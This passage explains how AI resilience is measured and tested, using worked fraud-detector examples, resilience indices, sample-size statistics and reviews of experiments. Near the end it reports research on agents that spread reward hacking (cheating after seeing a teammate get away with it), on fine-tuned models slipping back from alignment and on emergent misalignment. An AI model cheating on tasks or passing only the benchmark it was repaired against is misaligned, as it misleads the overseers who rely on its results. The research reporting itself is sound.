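The two fraud detectors described earlier both started with a score of 0.95. When criminals changed their methods at batch 20, detector A fell to 0.65 and the frozen detector B fell to 0.88. Detector A began to rise at batch 30 and settled at 0.93 from batch 50, while B stayed at 0.88. The banks require at least 0.85. In the table, Q(t) is a detector's score and Q₀(t) is its nominal score, the 0.95 it would have kept without the disturbance. The indicators follow a list by Moskalenko and colleagues, with recovery time counted from the disturbance, as in the working definition.

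| Indicator | Calculation | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | From the disturbance to the start of the rise | 10 batches | None, as it never rises |
| Recovery time | From the disturbance to a lasting return to 0.85 | 24.3 batches | 0 |
| Greatest drop | Largest value of Q₀(t) − Q(t) | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Total loss | Area between Q₀ and Q over 100 batches | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Rapidity | Slope of the curve during recovery, dQ/dt | 0.014 per batch | 0 |
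| Normalized integral | Area under Q divided by area under Q₀ | 0.924 | 0.941 |

Each indicator leaves something out. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026) points out that the greatest drop doesn't show how long the trouble lasted. Rapidity doesn't show how far the system fell. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disruptions to metro services, therefore recommends using measures of size, duration, area and rate together.

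The same name can also refer to different measures. Poulin and Kane found "rapidity" used for a length of time (where lower is better), the speed of recovery (where higher is better), and the speed of the fall. Moskalenko and colleagues define average rapidity as the greatest drop divided by the recovery time. If A's recovery runs from batch 30 to batch 50, this gives 0.30/20 = 0.015. The true slope is slightly lower, at 0.014, because the formula uses the full drop although A did not regain all of it. Dividing by the 24.3 batches in the table gives 0.012. Any published rapidity figure should therefore include its formula.

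Resilience figures depend on where one stage of the curve is judged to end and the next to begin. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, trained classifiers to find these boundaries because analysts who draw them by hand get different results. They used 457 simulated failures of wireless networks, most for training and the rest for testing. With the best classifiers, the overall resilience figures for the networks were off by less than 1% on average. For a simulated airport in bad weather, which the classifiers had never seen, average errors ranged from 1.65% to 9.56%. A bank comparing detectors whose indices differ by less than 2% would need better precision than that.

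### Why count time in batches

The horizontal axis of a machine-learning curve often shows data instead of hours. Moskalenko and colleagues measure the amount of training or test data that has passed through the system, or count mini-batches, which are small groups of examples processed together. This suits comparisons of learning methods, because a learning component recovers by processing new data. A faster computer might shorten A's recovery in hours, but A would still need the same number of batches. Evaluators have to fix the batch size, because A would appear to recover twice as fast if the bank put twice as many payments in each batch.

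Customers care how many hours recovery takes, though. A's recovery takes about a day if the bank processes a batch every hour, but more than three weeks if it processes one a day. A detector that is switched off processes no batches, so a week-long outage would take up no space on an axis that counts batches. Deadlines for restoring a service should therefore be in hours or days, even if engineers also count batches.

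### The area under the curve

The normalized integral combines the depth and length of a dip in one number. For a set E of disturbances, Moskalenko and colleagues calculate it for each disturbance and take the average:

R = (1/|E|) × Σ [ ∫ Q(t) dt / ∫ Q₀(t) dt ].

The sum covers every disturbance in E, |E| is the number of disturbances, and both integrals run from 0 to T, the end of the control period. An index of 1 means the system lost no performance. For the two detectors, there is one disturbance and T is 100 batches.

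| Batches | Area under A's curve | Area under B's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 0.95 × 20 = 19.0 | 0.95 × 20 = 19.0 |
| 20 to 30 | 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 | 0.88 × 10 = 8.8 |
| 30 to 50 | 0.79 × 20 = 15.8 | 0.88 × 20 = 17.6 |
| 50 to 100 | 0.93 × 50 = 46.5 | 0.88 × 50 = 44.0 |
| Total | 87.8 | 89.4 |

Between batches 30 and 50, A's score rises linearly from 0.65 to 0.93, so it averages 0.79 over that interval. The area under the nominal curve is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so A's index is 87.8/95 = 0.924 and B's is 89.4/95 = 0.941.

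Detector B never recovers, but it gets the higher score because it did more of its job over those 100 batches. The index measures how much performance a system kept, and a system can keep a lot of performance without being able to repair itself.

The ranking also depends on when the bank stops counting. At batch 100, A is 1.6 behind B. From batch 50 onwards, A gains 0.05 on B with every batch, so it needs another 1.6/0.05 = 32 batches to catch up.

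| Control period | A's index | B's index |
|---|---|---|
| 50 batches | 0.869 | 0.956 |
| 100 batches | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| 132 batches | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| 200 batches | 0.952 | 0.934 |
| 1,000 batches | 0.973 | 0.928 |

Poulin and Kane note that if a system recovers fully, its index approaches 1 as the control period grows, however bad the dip was. A supplier could therefore make almost any temporary collapse look negligible by measuring for long enough. A supplier of frozen models would choose a short period instead.

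Moskalenko and colleagues base the control period on an estimate of the average interval between disturbances. This is sensible because the result then shows how much a system loses before the next disturbance. B's early lead matters more if criminals change their methods about every 100 batches, but A has time to make up its losses if they do so every 200. The bank should choose the period before anyone sees the curves, and should report results for a second period if the ranking depends on that choice.

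Poulin and Kane advise against using the curve to set the start and end of the control period, for example by measuring from the first drop until recovery. Different systems would then have different control periods. B would have no control period if recovery meant a return to 0.95, and a control period of zero length if it meant a return to 0.85. Measuring from the first drop also gives no credit to a detector that keeps up its performance for 20 batches after the criminals change their methods.

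The nominal level, Q₀, is also a choice. Suppose the new methods are so hard to spot that even the best possible detector would score only 0.93. The bank might reasonably lower Q₀ to 0.93 from batch 20 onwards, which reduces the nominal area to 93.4. A's index then rises to 0.940 and B's to 0.957, and A counts as fully recovered. Poulin and Kane recommend adjusting the reference in this way when a disturbance changes what users need or what is achievable, though they warn that working out the new reference can be as hard as modelling the system. A supplier shouldn't be free to make the adjustment alone, because lowering the reference raises every score.

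### When 95% counts as recovery

A system may never return to exactly its earlier level of performance, so analysts usually set the recovery threshold somewhat below it. One study in Poulin and Kane's review used 95% of a transit system's daily ridership. Moskalenko and colleagues count a model's adaptation to concept drift as successful if performance reaches at least 95% of its level before the disturbance.

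For the detectors, that level is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. A has to gain 0.2525 from its lowest point, which takes about 18 batches at 0.014 per batch, so it passes at about batch 48, or 28 batches after the disturbance. B fails because 0.88 is only 92.6% of its earlier score, even though it never left the acceptable set. Under a 90% rule, the threshold would be 0.855, and B would pass without ever having fallen below it.

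The 95% rule compares a system with its past performance, while the acceptable set compares it with what its users need. When the two disagree, the users' requirement should take precedence. The rule can be too lenient as well as too strict. For example, a medical model that drops from 0.99 to 0.95 passes it, even if doctors need 0.97. The rule is more useful in a laboratory, where researchers may want to compare models that don't have users yet.

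Moskalenko and colleagues stop the adaptation once performance has not improved for a set number of iterations, or after a maximum number of steps. Detector A spent ten batches at 0.65 before retraining had any effect, so an evaluator who stopped after five batches without improvement would conclude that A never recovers. The evaluator should therefore wait longer than it takes customers to report fraud and the bank to retrain the detector on those reports.

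### Several functions and several curves

In 2017 the Oroville dam in the United States nearly collapsed. *What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?* (2019) draws several resilience curves for the crisis and finds that the scores depend on the timescale and on whether the dam's function is to store water or to release it. These two functions conflict, and AI systems have similar conflicts. A bank could catch a larger share of fraud by blocking more payments. Its curve for fraud would show a recovery, but its curve for honest customers would show a new disturbance. If the share of honest payments that go through fell from 99% to 96%, a bank with a million honest payments a day would wrongly block 30,000 more. The bank therefore needs a separate curve for each function in its acceptable set.

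One curve also covers only one disturbance. In *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024), Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte distinguish three meanings of resilience: a capacity, the process of responding to an event, and the outcome. A curve records an outcome, from which an analyst can draw conclusions about the process. The capacity is harder to assess, because a single event may not use all of it. If a dike holds during a flood, the pumps behind it never run, and the curve doesn't show whether they work. Halekotte and colleagues also point out that an event can destroy backup equipment. Performance might then return to normal even though the system is less able to survive the next event, and the curve would look the same as if the backup were intact.

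They therefore want evaluators to use many curves, but combining those curves can hide failures. A system with an index of 0.99 for each of nine disturbances and 0.50 for a tenth has an average of 0.941, the same as detector B. The working definition requires an adequate result for each disturbance, so evaluators should report the lowest index as well as the average.

Averaging the curves themselves is worse. Suppose a detector falls from 0.95 to 0.77 for ten batches in each of two test runs, starting at batch 20 in one and at batch 40 in the other. Both runs drop below the required 0.85, but when one is at 0.77 the other is at 0.95, so the average curve never falls below 0.86 and the detector appears to have always met the requirement. The average curve gives the right total loss, but the wrong depth, duration and recovery time. Poulin and Kane found that some authors had calculated their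 indicators from averaged curves. It is safer to calculate each indicator for each run and then report how the results vary.

*Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen and colleagues, 2018) illustrates lasting improvement, the optional clause in the checklist, with a system that falls below its failure threshold in one event and stays above it in the next. This is evidence of adaptation only if the second event was at least as severe as the first.

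A score for improvement can be misleading. *RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025) presents a tool that calculates many resilience indicators, including one for antifragility, which means that a system becomes more resilient from one disturbance to the next. Koenig and colleagues applied it to four models that identify gases in a pipe from sensors that gradually degrade. The model that never retrained was the least accurate, with accuracy always below 80%, but it got the highest antifragility score. A model designed for lifelong learning got the lowest. When they used another method to decide where each dip in performance began and ended, the score of the model that never retrained almost doubled, and the lifelong learning model got no score because it had only one dip. They conclude that this simple notion of antifragility may not capture what people want from it.

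### Trading normal performance against resilience

The index has another weakness, which is that it compares each system with its own nominal level. A detector that always scores 0.60 has a perfect index of 1, because it never falls below its usual standard. Designers therefore have to consider normal performance too. Moskalenko and colleagues describe a formula that weighs the two:

g* = arg max { η·J(g) + (1 − η)·R(g) }.

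Here g is a choice of the system's parameters and settings, such as how often it retrains. J(g) is the system's performance in normal conditions, and R(g) is its resilience index. The weight η (eta) ranges from 0, where only resilience counts, to 1, where only normal performance counts. The formula selects g*, the choice with the highest weighted total.

Detectors A and B have the same normal performance, so over 100 batches the formula selects B at every η below 1. A third detector, C, scores 0.90 in normal conditions and 0.89 after the criminals change their methods. The area under its curve is 0.90 × 20 + 0.89 × 80 = 89.2, a little less than B's 89.4. But its nominal area is 90, so its index is 89.2 / 90 = 0.991. With equal weights, B and C are practically tied at 0.946. If the bank gives resilience any more weight than normal performance, the formula selects C, even though its area is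 smaller than B's.

Using the same reference for every candidate fixes this. With a reference of 0.95, C's index is 0.939, and B scores higher on both normal performance and resilience.

We still have to choose η, and one reasonable option is the share of time the bank expects to spend without a disturbance. If we also replace R with the average score during disturbances, in the same units as J, the formula gives the expected score over all time. That would suit a bank whose losses are proportional to the shortfall in its score, but not a hospital, where a brief collapse can kill people and months of slightly better service can't make up for it.

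### For and against a single index

Software that searches through thousands of designs needs one number to rank them by. A single index that everyone agrees on beforehand also prevents a supplier from calculating six indicators and advertising the most flattering one. Moskalenko and colleagues give the integral special attention because it reflects both how much performance a system keeps and how fast it recovers, so a designer can't improve the score by ignoring one of them.

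The main objection is that very different events can have the same area. A drop of 0.50 that lasts 4 batches and a drop of 0.02 that lasts 100 both have an area of 2.0. Starting from 0.95, the first takes a detector to 0.45, well below a hard floor of 0.60, while customers might never notice the second. The integral weights every unit of lost performance equally, whenever it occurs and however low the score already is. Bruneau and colleagues themselves wrote that no single measure of performance could adequately capture a community's resilience. Poulin and Kane go further and advise against calling any one measure "resilience".

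More complicated indices still rely on assumptions, which tend to be harder to see. The index in Koenig and colleagues' tool multiplies several indicators, including the slope of the recovery divided by the slope of the fall. Detector A's score fell from one batch to the next, so its ratio is 0.014/0.30, or about 0.047. If the bank had recorded scores ten times as often, the same sudden fall would look ten times as steep, and the ratio and the whole index would be about a tenth as large. Koenig and colleagues also warn that this ratio has no upper limit, while several of the other factors can't exceed 1, so multiplying them gives the indicators unintended weights.

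*What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?* rejects the curve altogether because it hides the adaptive actions that saved the Oroville dam. A curve can't explain why a system recovered. If radiologists quietly correct a model's mistakes, the hospital's curve stays flat, and a manager might conclude that it needs fewer radiologists. Evaluators should therefore also record what people did. But the curve is still the best evidence of whether the service fell too far or for too long, which that record might not show.

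I think a single index is useful for choosing among systems that have already met separate requirements. The bank should first reject any detector that falls below the floor, misses the recovery deadline or fails on another function. It should publish the results of these checks along with the integral. If the bank requires 0.85 within 30 batches, A and B both pass, and it can choose between them using the index over the agreed control period. If it requires 0.90 instead, B fails, even though its index over 100 batches is higher.

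## Testing whether an AI system is resilient

Detector A recovered once, from one change in criminals' methods. It might not recover from the next change, which could be larger or come when the bank has too few labelled payments. Evaluators have to disturb a system many times to find out how often it fails to recover.

### The procedure

Moskalenko and colleagues describe a test that treats the AI system as a black box, so the evaluator needs only the system's inputs and outputs. Adapted to the working definition, the test has five steps.

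1. Fix the claim. Besides the items on the checklist, this means choosing the largest acceptable probability that the system falls short. The evaluator also sets the batch size and the length of each record before the first run.
2. Draw disturbances at random from the class that the claim covers.
3. Put the system in its starting state, apply the disturbance and record a curve for each function. A few runs should have no disturbance, to show the normal level.
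4. Score the run as a pass or a failure.
5. Count the failures and calculate how high the true probability of failure could be.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong with a system that learns, because the statistics in step 5 assume that runs are independent. The method comes from *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to robustness and required that a network carry nothing over from one trial to the next. A frozen classifier meets that condition automatically. But if the hospital tests a model that retrains, with a scanner change on Monday and a memory fault on Tuesday, Tuesday's result depends on what the model learned on Monday. The evaluator therefore has to restore the weights, the training data, any stored notes and any files that an agent has changed between runs. If the claim is about repeated disturbances, the whole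 sequence counts as one run.

The scoring rule in step 4 can change the result. Moskalenko and colleagues count a run as a failure if its integral index is at or below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.93, detector A fails and B passes. The results are reversed when the bank requires a score of 0.90 within 30 batches. Since the claim is about floors and deadlines, the evaluator should score those directly.

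### How many runs

Let q be the true probability that the system falls short, and q̂ the share of test runs in which it did. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often q̂ will be too optimistic. For N independent runs and any margin η,

Pr[q − q̂ ≥ η] ≤ e^(−2Nη²).

To keep this chance at or below δ, we need e^(−2Nη²) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives 2Nη² ≥ ln(1/δ), and so

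N ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2η²).

With η = δ = 0.05, the number of runs is 2.996/0.005, which rounds up to 600. If the hospital tolerates a 10% chance of falling short, the system passes with at most 30 failures, because 30 is 5% of 600 and the margin adds 5 percentage points.

This test limits only one kind of mistake, passing a bad system. A good system whose true q is 5% would have more than 30 failures almost half the time, and its supplier would have reason to complain. To protect both sides, the evaluator can put the cut-off halfway, at 7.5%. The margin is then only 2.5 points in each direction, and because N depends on the square of the margin, the number of runs rises to about 2,400. (Baluta and colleagues' formula for a test of fixed size, 12 ln(1/δ)/η², asks for about 14,400 because it rests on a looser bound.)

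Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds whatever q is. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution would let the system pass with up to 47 failures in 600 runs. If no run fails, 29 runs are enough, because a system with q above 10% would get through 29 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. Stricter requirements need many more runs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, point out that if the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 independent cases will find no failures about 37% of the time.

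The working definition sets a probability for *each* disturbance, but a random sample of disturbances estimates only the average across them. So if ten kinds of scanner change matter, the hospital needs 600 runs of each, or 6,000 in all. It doesn't need a stricter δ to allow for running ten tests, because a system that handles one kind badly has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that kind.

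Attackers choose their alterations deliberately, so an evaluator testing against attacks has to search for the worst case. Moskalenko and colleagues recommend an evolutionary search, which tries many alterations and keeps the most harmful, and doesn't need access to the model's internals. They use it for strong changes to a few pixels and for weak changes to all pixels, because these two attacks give the most varied results. If a search finds no harmful alteration, the search itself may have been poor. Random sampling can still be informative. Baluta and colleagues measured how far they could alter an image before more than about one random alteration in a thousand fooled the network. This distance correlated strongly with the size of the smallest alteration that two well-known attacks needed to fool it.

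Testing resilience takes far longer than testing robustness, which may need only one answer per trial. A run of detector A lasts 100 batches. At one batch an hour, 600 runs on a single copy would take nearly seven years, so the bank has to replay recorded payments on many copies at once. It can't do the same with its staff. If the system's boundary includes engineers and the bank holds three full drills, all successful, it can be 95% confident only that the chance of failure is below 63%. Evaluators can replace the staff with delays drawn from past incidents, but the result then depends on how accurate those records are.

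### Stopping early

If a system fails 20 of its first 24 runs, there is little point in doing 576 more. But an evaluator who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they look good will pass too many bad systems, because each check is another chance for a bad system to look good by luck.

Baluta and colleagues solve this by planning a series of quick tests. Suppose the evaluator wants to pass systems with q up to θ and fail those above θ + η. Each quick test asks an easier question, whether q is below some θ₁ or above some θ₂, and needs

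N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ_min)

runs. A wide gap between θ₁ and θ₂ makes N small. The method starts with wide intervals on either side of the target and halves them until one gives an answer. If none does, it tests the interval from θ to θ + η itself. To keep the total chance of error within δ, it divides δ by the maximum number of tests, n, so δ_min = δ/n. In their example, θ is 0.1, η is 0.001, δ is 0.01 and the true q is 0.3. Their fixed-size formula would need more than 55 million samples, while the series of quick tests fails the network after 4,246.

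The saving depends on the settings. For the hospital, with θ = η = δ = 0.05, the first quick test takes 24 runs and fails the system if nine or more go badly. But the algorithm skips the quick test for passing, because its interval, from 0 to 0.05, is no wider than η. A system that never failed would therefore need every remaining test, which takes about 4,100 runs if each test uses new runs, compared with about 2,400 for the fixed test.

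Li and colleagues replace the series with a single test that updates its limits on q as results come in. It passes the system once the upper limit falls to θ, fails it once the lower limit rises above θ + η, and otherwise returns no verdict. Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee when checked repeatedly, so the test either divides the permitted error among planned checks or uses limits that hold at every check. Suppose the hospital sets θ at 0.10, its real requirement, and plans ten checks with an error of 0.5% each. A system with no failures can then pass after 51 runs, which is more than the 29 needed with a single check but far fewer than 4,100. *PRoA* (2022), a method for testing robustness, uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality that also lets the tester stop at any time.

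Li and colleagues tried their method on compilers, programs that make a model run faster and may slightly change its arithmetic. They checked whether the compiled model gave the same prediction as the original when they slightly altered an input. Of 840 cases, 817 passed, 4 failed and 19 got no verdict. In a related comparison, the older method needed about four times as many samples. Neither experiment involved recovery, but the same mathematics applies to recovery tests if each run ends in pass or fail and the evaluator resets the system each time. Allowing no verdict is also useful, because an evaluator who had to choose pass or fail would sometimes have to guess.

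### Image classifiers under faults, attacks and drift

Moskalenko's group ran some of the first experiments that covered all three kinds of disturbance. They flipped random bits in a random share of a network's weights, altered images, and simulated concept drift by swapping class labels and letting the network keep training. They recommended reporting the median and the spread of the middle half of the results, because some bits and pixels matter far more than others. These statistics are fine for comparing networks, but the median would be the same even if the worst tenth of runs all ended in collapse.

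A later experiment from the group, *Model and Method for Providing Resilience to Resource-Constrained AI-System* (2024), compared ways of preparing a network for disturbances. One version had ordinary training. Another trained on the kind of disturbance it would face. The third used meta-learning, in which training repeatedly disturbs the network, lets it adapt, and rewards settings from which it adapts well. The experimenters applied 100 disturbances of each type and let the networks adapt on a small set of labelled images. (The paper gives the number of adaptation steps as 20, although its own formula, 16 images for each of 10 classes in batches of 4, makes it 40. It also gives the share of damaged weights as 0.1 in one place and 0.3 in another.)

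The table shows the average integral index for ResNet-110, a standard image network, at the setting the paper found best.

| Disturbance | Ordinary training | Training on that disturbance | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips | 0.791 | 0.953 | 0.988 |
| Altered images | 0.784 | 0.853 | 0.917 |
| A change of task | 0.805 | Not reported | 0.988 |

A second type of network gave similar results. Most of the recovery depended on labelled images. When the meta-trained ResNet could adapt only without labels, its index fell by 9.7% under attack and 11.3% after bit flips, compared with about 3% when it had only the labelled images. A hospital that can't label new scans quickly should therefore expect less recovery than the table shows.

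In terms of the working definition, this experiment measures the total loss within a fixed budget of adaptation steps. It sets no floor or deadline, and it doesn't check whether the recovery lasts. The averages also can't support a claim about each disturbance. Even if the experimenters had scored every run as a pass or a fail, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 12 percentage points for 100 runs.

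### Groups of agents

*Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* tests groups of agents in a game where they pick apples from a patch of trees. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group loses if everyone does, because apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain and never grow back once they are all gone. The experimenters disrupt the game by changing the environment or by adding agents that overharvest. They use agents trained by trial and error and agents that rely on language models.

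For each measure of the group's welfare, such as the number of apples left or how equally the agents share them, they compare a disrupted run with an undisrupted one. If the disruption starts at time tᵢ, the fall lasts Δt_f and the recovery period lasts Δt_r, the score is

J = (tᵢ + F·Δt_f + G·Δt_r) / (tᵢ + Δt_f + Δt_r).

F is the area under the disrupted curve during the fall divided by the area under the undisrupted curve, and G is the same ratio for the recovery. When normal performance is constant, J equals the normalized integral from the previous section. For detector A over 100 batches, J is 0.924.

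The formula counts performance before the disruption as perfect, so starting the record earlier raises the score. If the same fall and recovery had begun at batch 120 instead of batch 20, in a record 100 batches longer, A would have scored 0.962. Evaluators should therefore start every record the same length of time before the disruption. The comparison curve can also make scores misleading. A group that strips the trees bare even without a disruption already performs poorly, so adding a greedy agent will hardly lower its score.

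The method then combines scores across successive disruptions, rewarding groups that cope better each time and penalizing those that cope worse. It is therefore one of the few tests of lasting improvement, which the checklist treats as optional. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* extends the approach to compare people with language models, a comparison for which it found no consistent benchmark.

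Metrics for single agents are less developed. *Defining AI Agents* collects researchers' proposals, including the Tool Dexterity Index of AlShikh and colleagues (2025). An agent gets 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, and the index is the total divided by the number of opportunities. An agent that has ten opportunities, uses the right tool eight times, misuses one tool and ignores a better one once scores 0.65. The score is the same whether the misuse comes at step two, with time to repair the damage, or at step ten, where it deletes the finished work, so the index measures skill with tools but doesn't show whether the agent recovered.

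The self-recovery rate described earlier gives zero to an agent that never needs to recover. An evaluator can fix this by injecting the same error into every agent's work and dividing the number of recoveries by the number of injected errors. The 2026 benchmarks that break agents' tools already inject faults. They test whether an agent still completes its task, which covers the return to acceptable service, and some also count the extra tool calls, which covers part of the budget. The run ends when the task does, so they don't test whether the agent will still be working properly a week later.

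Bad behaviour can also continue after its cause is gone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid ran 17 experiments on agents built from six leading models. Of the agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated once they had seen a teammate get away with it. They kept cheating on new tasks, so changing the task did not bring them back to the acceptable set. The experiments mainly test the class of disturbances, and they show that one agent's misconduct is a disturbance to the others.

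That result also affects how evaluators count test runs. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Because the agents influence one another, they are not independent, and each network counts as one run. An evaluator who counted it as 256 runs would be far too confident in the results.

### Language models that slip back

Developers usually make a language model helpful and safe by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, tested how well the effect survives more training. They trained models on examples of the behaviour they wanted, such as positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on examples of the opposite. Performance dropped quickly until it was close to its level before fine-tuning, and then dropped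 much more slowly. The initial drop was faster in models trained on more examples of the wanted behaviour. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training data, the huge body of text a model first learns from.

Ji and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. There are so few alignment examples compared with the pre-training text that a small new dataset disturbs the alignment far more than it disturbs what the model learned in pre-training. Under the working definition, the later fine-tuning is the disturbance, and the experiment tests whether the model stays in the acceptable set. The model returns to an earlier state, but not one its developers want, which is why the acceptable set needs its own justification. Nobody tried to repair the models, so the experiment doesn't test recovery.

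In emergent misalignment, training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore such a model. In one case, 30 training steps on 120 examples of secure code reduced the measured misalignment to zero. This tests whether the model returns to the acceptable set and whether it does so within the budget, and the result is very good on both counts.

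This result doesn't show how long the repair lasts. If 120 examples can undo the damage, a similarly small amount of training might undo the repair. Ji and colleagues' results make that a reasonable worry. A fuller test would damage the model, repair it, train it on ordinary data as a customer might, and then measure its behaviour again. The last step would check whether service stays acceptable for the required period, which neither experiment does.

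### How a good result can mislead

A system may pass a resilience test because it was trained on the same disturbances. *Model and Method for Providing Resilience to Resource-Constrained AI-System* partly guards against this. It flipped bits in the most sensitive weights during training and in random weights during testing. For altered images, it trained with a fast method that uses the network's internals and tested with the evolutionary search. But both image attacks had the same maximum size, 3 brightness levels out of 255, and the experimenters didn't try other strengths. The result is therefore good evidence about a new method of attack at a familiar strength, but provides little evidence about larger attacks or kinds of disturbance that were absent from training.

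Most tests also apply one disturbance at a time. In 2023 Moskalenko and colleagues found virtually no studies that combined two or more types, although real disturbances often coincide. For example, an attacker may strike just after a software update, when engineers expect odd results and are slow to suspect anything. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten kinds of disturbance make 45 pairs, and testing each pair 600 times would take 27,000 runs. Evaluators can start with pairs in which one disturbance makes it harder to recover from the other. For the hospital, that might be a new scanner and the loss of the labelled images needed for retraining.

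A model may also recover only on the benchmark. If engineers repair a misaligned model and check it with the same 50 questions that revealed the problem, it may have learned to answer those and similar questions well but still misbehave elsewhere. This matters because misbehaviour can appear outside the task where it began, as cheating did with Vaid's agents. The evaluator should withhold some tasks from the engineers and use them only after the repair. If many businesses adapt the model to their own needs, a few of the withheld tasks should resemble those customers' work.

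The hardest problem to see is one defence weakening another. In the two older studies mentioned earlier, training against attacks undid some of a network's tolerance to hardware faults, and adapting to unlabelled data made a network easier to attack. Moskalenko and colleagues, who cite both studies, also warned that defences against a single disturbance can conflict. For instance, using several different models to absorb the disturbance may not fit with a plan to adapt by making one network more powerful. Other combinations waste money because the second defence adds computation without protection.

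The more recent results in *Model and Method for Providing Resilience to Resource-Constrained AI-System* are more encouraging. Its meta-learning could use a different type of disturbance at each step, and the networks then did better against faults, attacks and changes of task. This suggests that defences don't have to conflict when a network is trained for several disturbances from the start. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the experiments tested each disturbance separately, on small images, and weren't designed to measure whether one defence weakened another.

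To find out whether two defences conflict, an evaluator needs to test four versions of the system against every disturbance: one with neither defence, two with one defence each, and one with both. Suppose a defence against attacks raises the pass rate on attack runs from 60% to 90% but lowers the pass rate on fault runs from 95% to 80%. An evaluator who tested only attacks would consider the defence a success. But if the system meets nine faults for every attack, its overall pass rate falls from 91.5% to 81%.

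### Planning tests before and after release

FAIREST is an American project on how to plan such tests for military AI. The Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsored it through SERC, a research network for systems engineering. Emma Meno of Virginia Tech led the work with Tyler Cody, and Peter Beling led it before her. Their involvement links the project directly to the systems theory of learning described earlier.

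The final report, SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025), divides testing into three phases: resilience planning, resilient response and human-AI teaming. Nine elements across these phases help planners turn a general goal of resilience into testable requirements. The elements form a network rather than a fixed sequence, so a result in one phase can lead planners back to another. A later summary, SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2026), lists only eight requirements: degradation detection, root cause attribution, response, evaluation, operator confidence, operator readiness, execution assurance and retesting.

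Two of the eight concern the operator, whom most of the experiments above leave out. An AI system might recover in a minute and still be useless if the crew no longer trusts it, or if nobody is ready to take over during that minute. Root cause attribution is also valuable, because the right repair depends on whether a sensor, the data or the model has failed. Under the working definition, detection and attribution are means of recovery and not part of resilience, but engineers can test them separately to learn why a system missed its deadline.

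The project tried its method on a simulated group of agents crossing a minefield as visibility fell. The agents hit fewer mines with a strategy based on FAIREST than with the degraded model alone. Almost any sensible response to poor visibility should beat continuing with the degraded model, so this demonstrates the method more than it tests it. A stronger comparison would be with a simple rule, such as slowing down or stopping when the image gets too dark. SERC leaves two important tasks for later: setting the threshold values that a model must meet, and modelling cyberattacks with the people who test for them. Until someone sets the thresholds, planners can use the framework to decide what to measure but not to judge whether a system has passed.

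Testing can continue after release, because every real incident also tests the system. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies measures from traditional engineering, such as the average time between failures, to the public status records of AI platforms including OpenAI's. Real incidents include disturbances that no evaluator thought of, and they show how staff respond outside a drill.

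Status records have two weaknesses as evidence. Mishra and colleagues describe AI systems as "better than new" after repair, because each version is supposed to improve on the last. Five quick recoveries by last year's model may therefore be poor evidence of how this year's will recover, and an evaluator who combines records from both is averaging over different systems. The records also depend on someone noticing that a service has failed. A status page would have shown normal service during the nine days when nobody noticed the triage model's errors.
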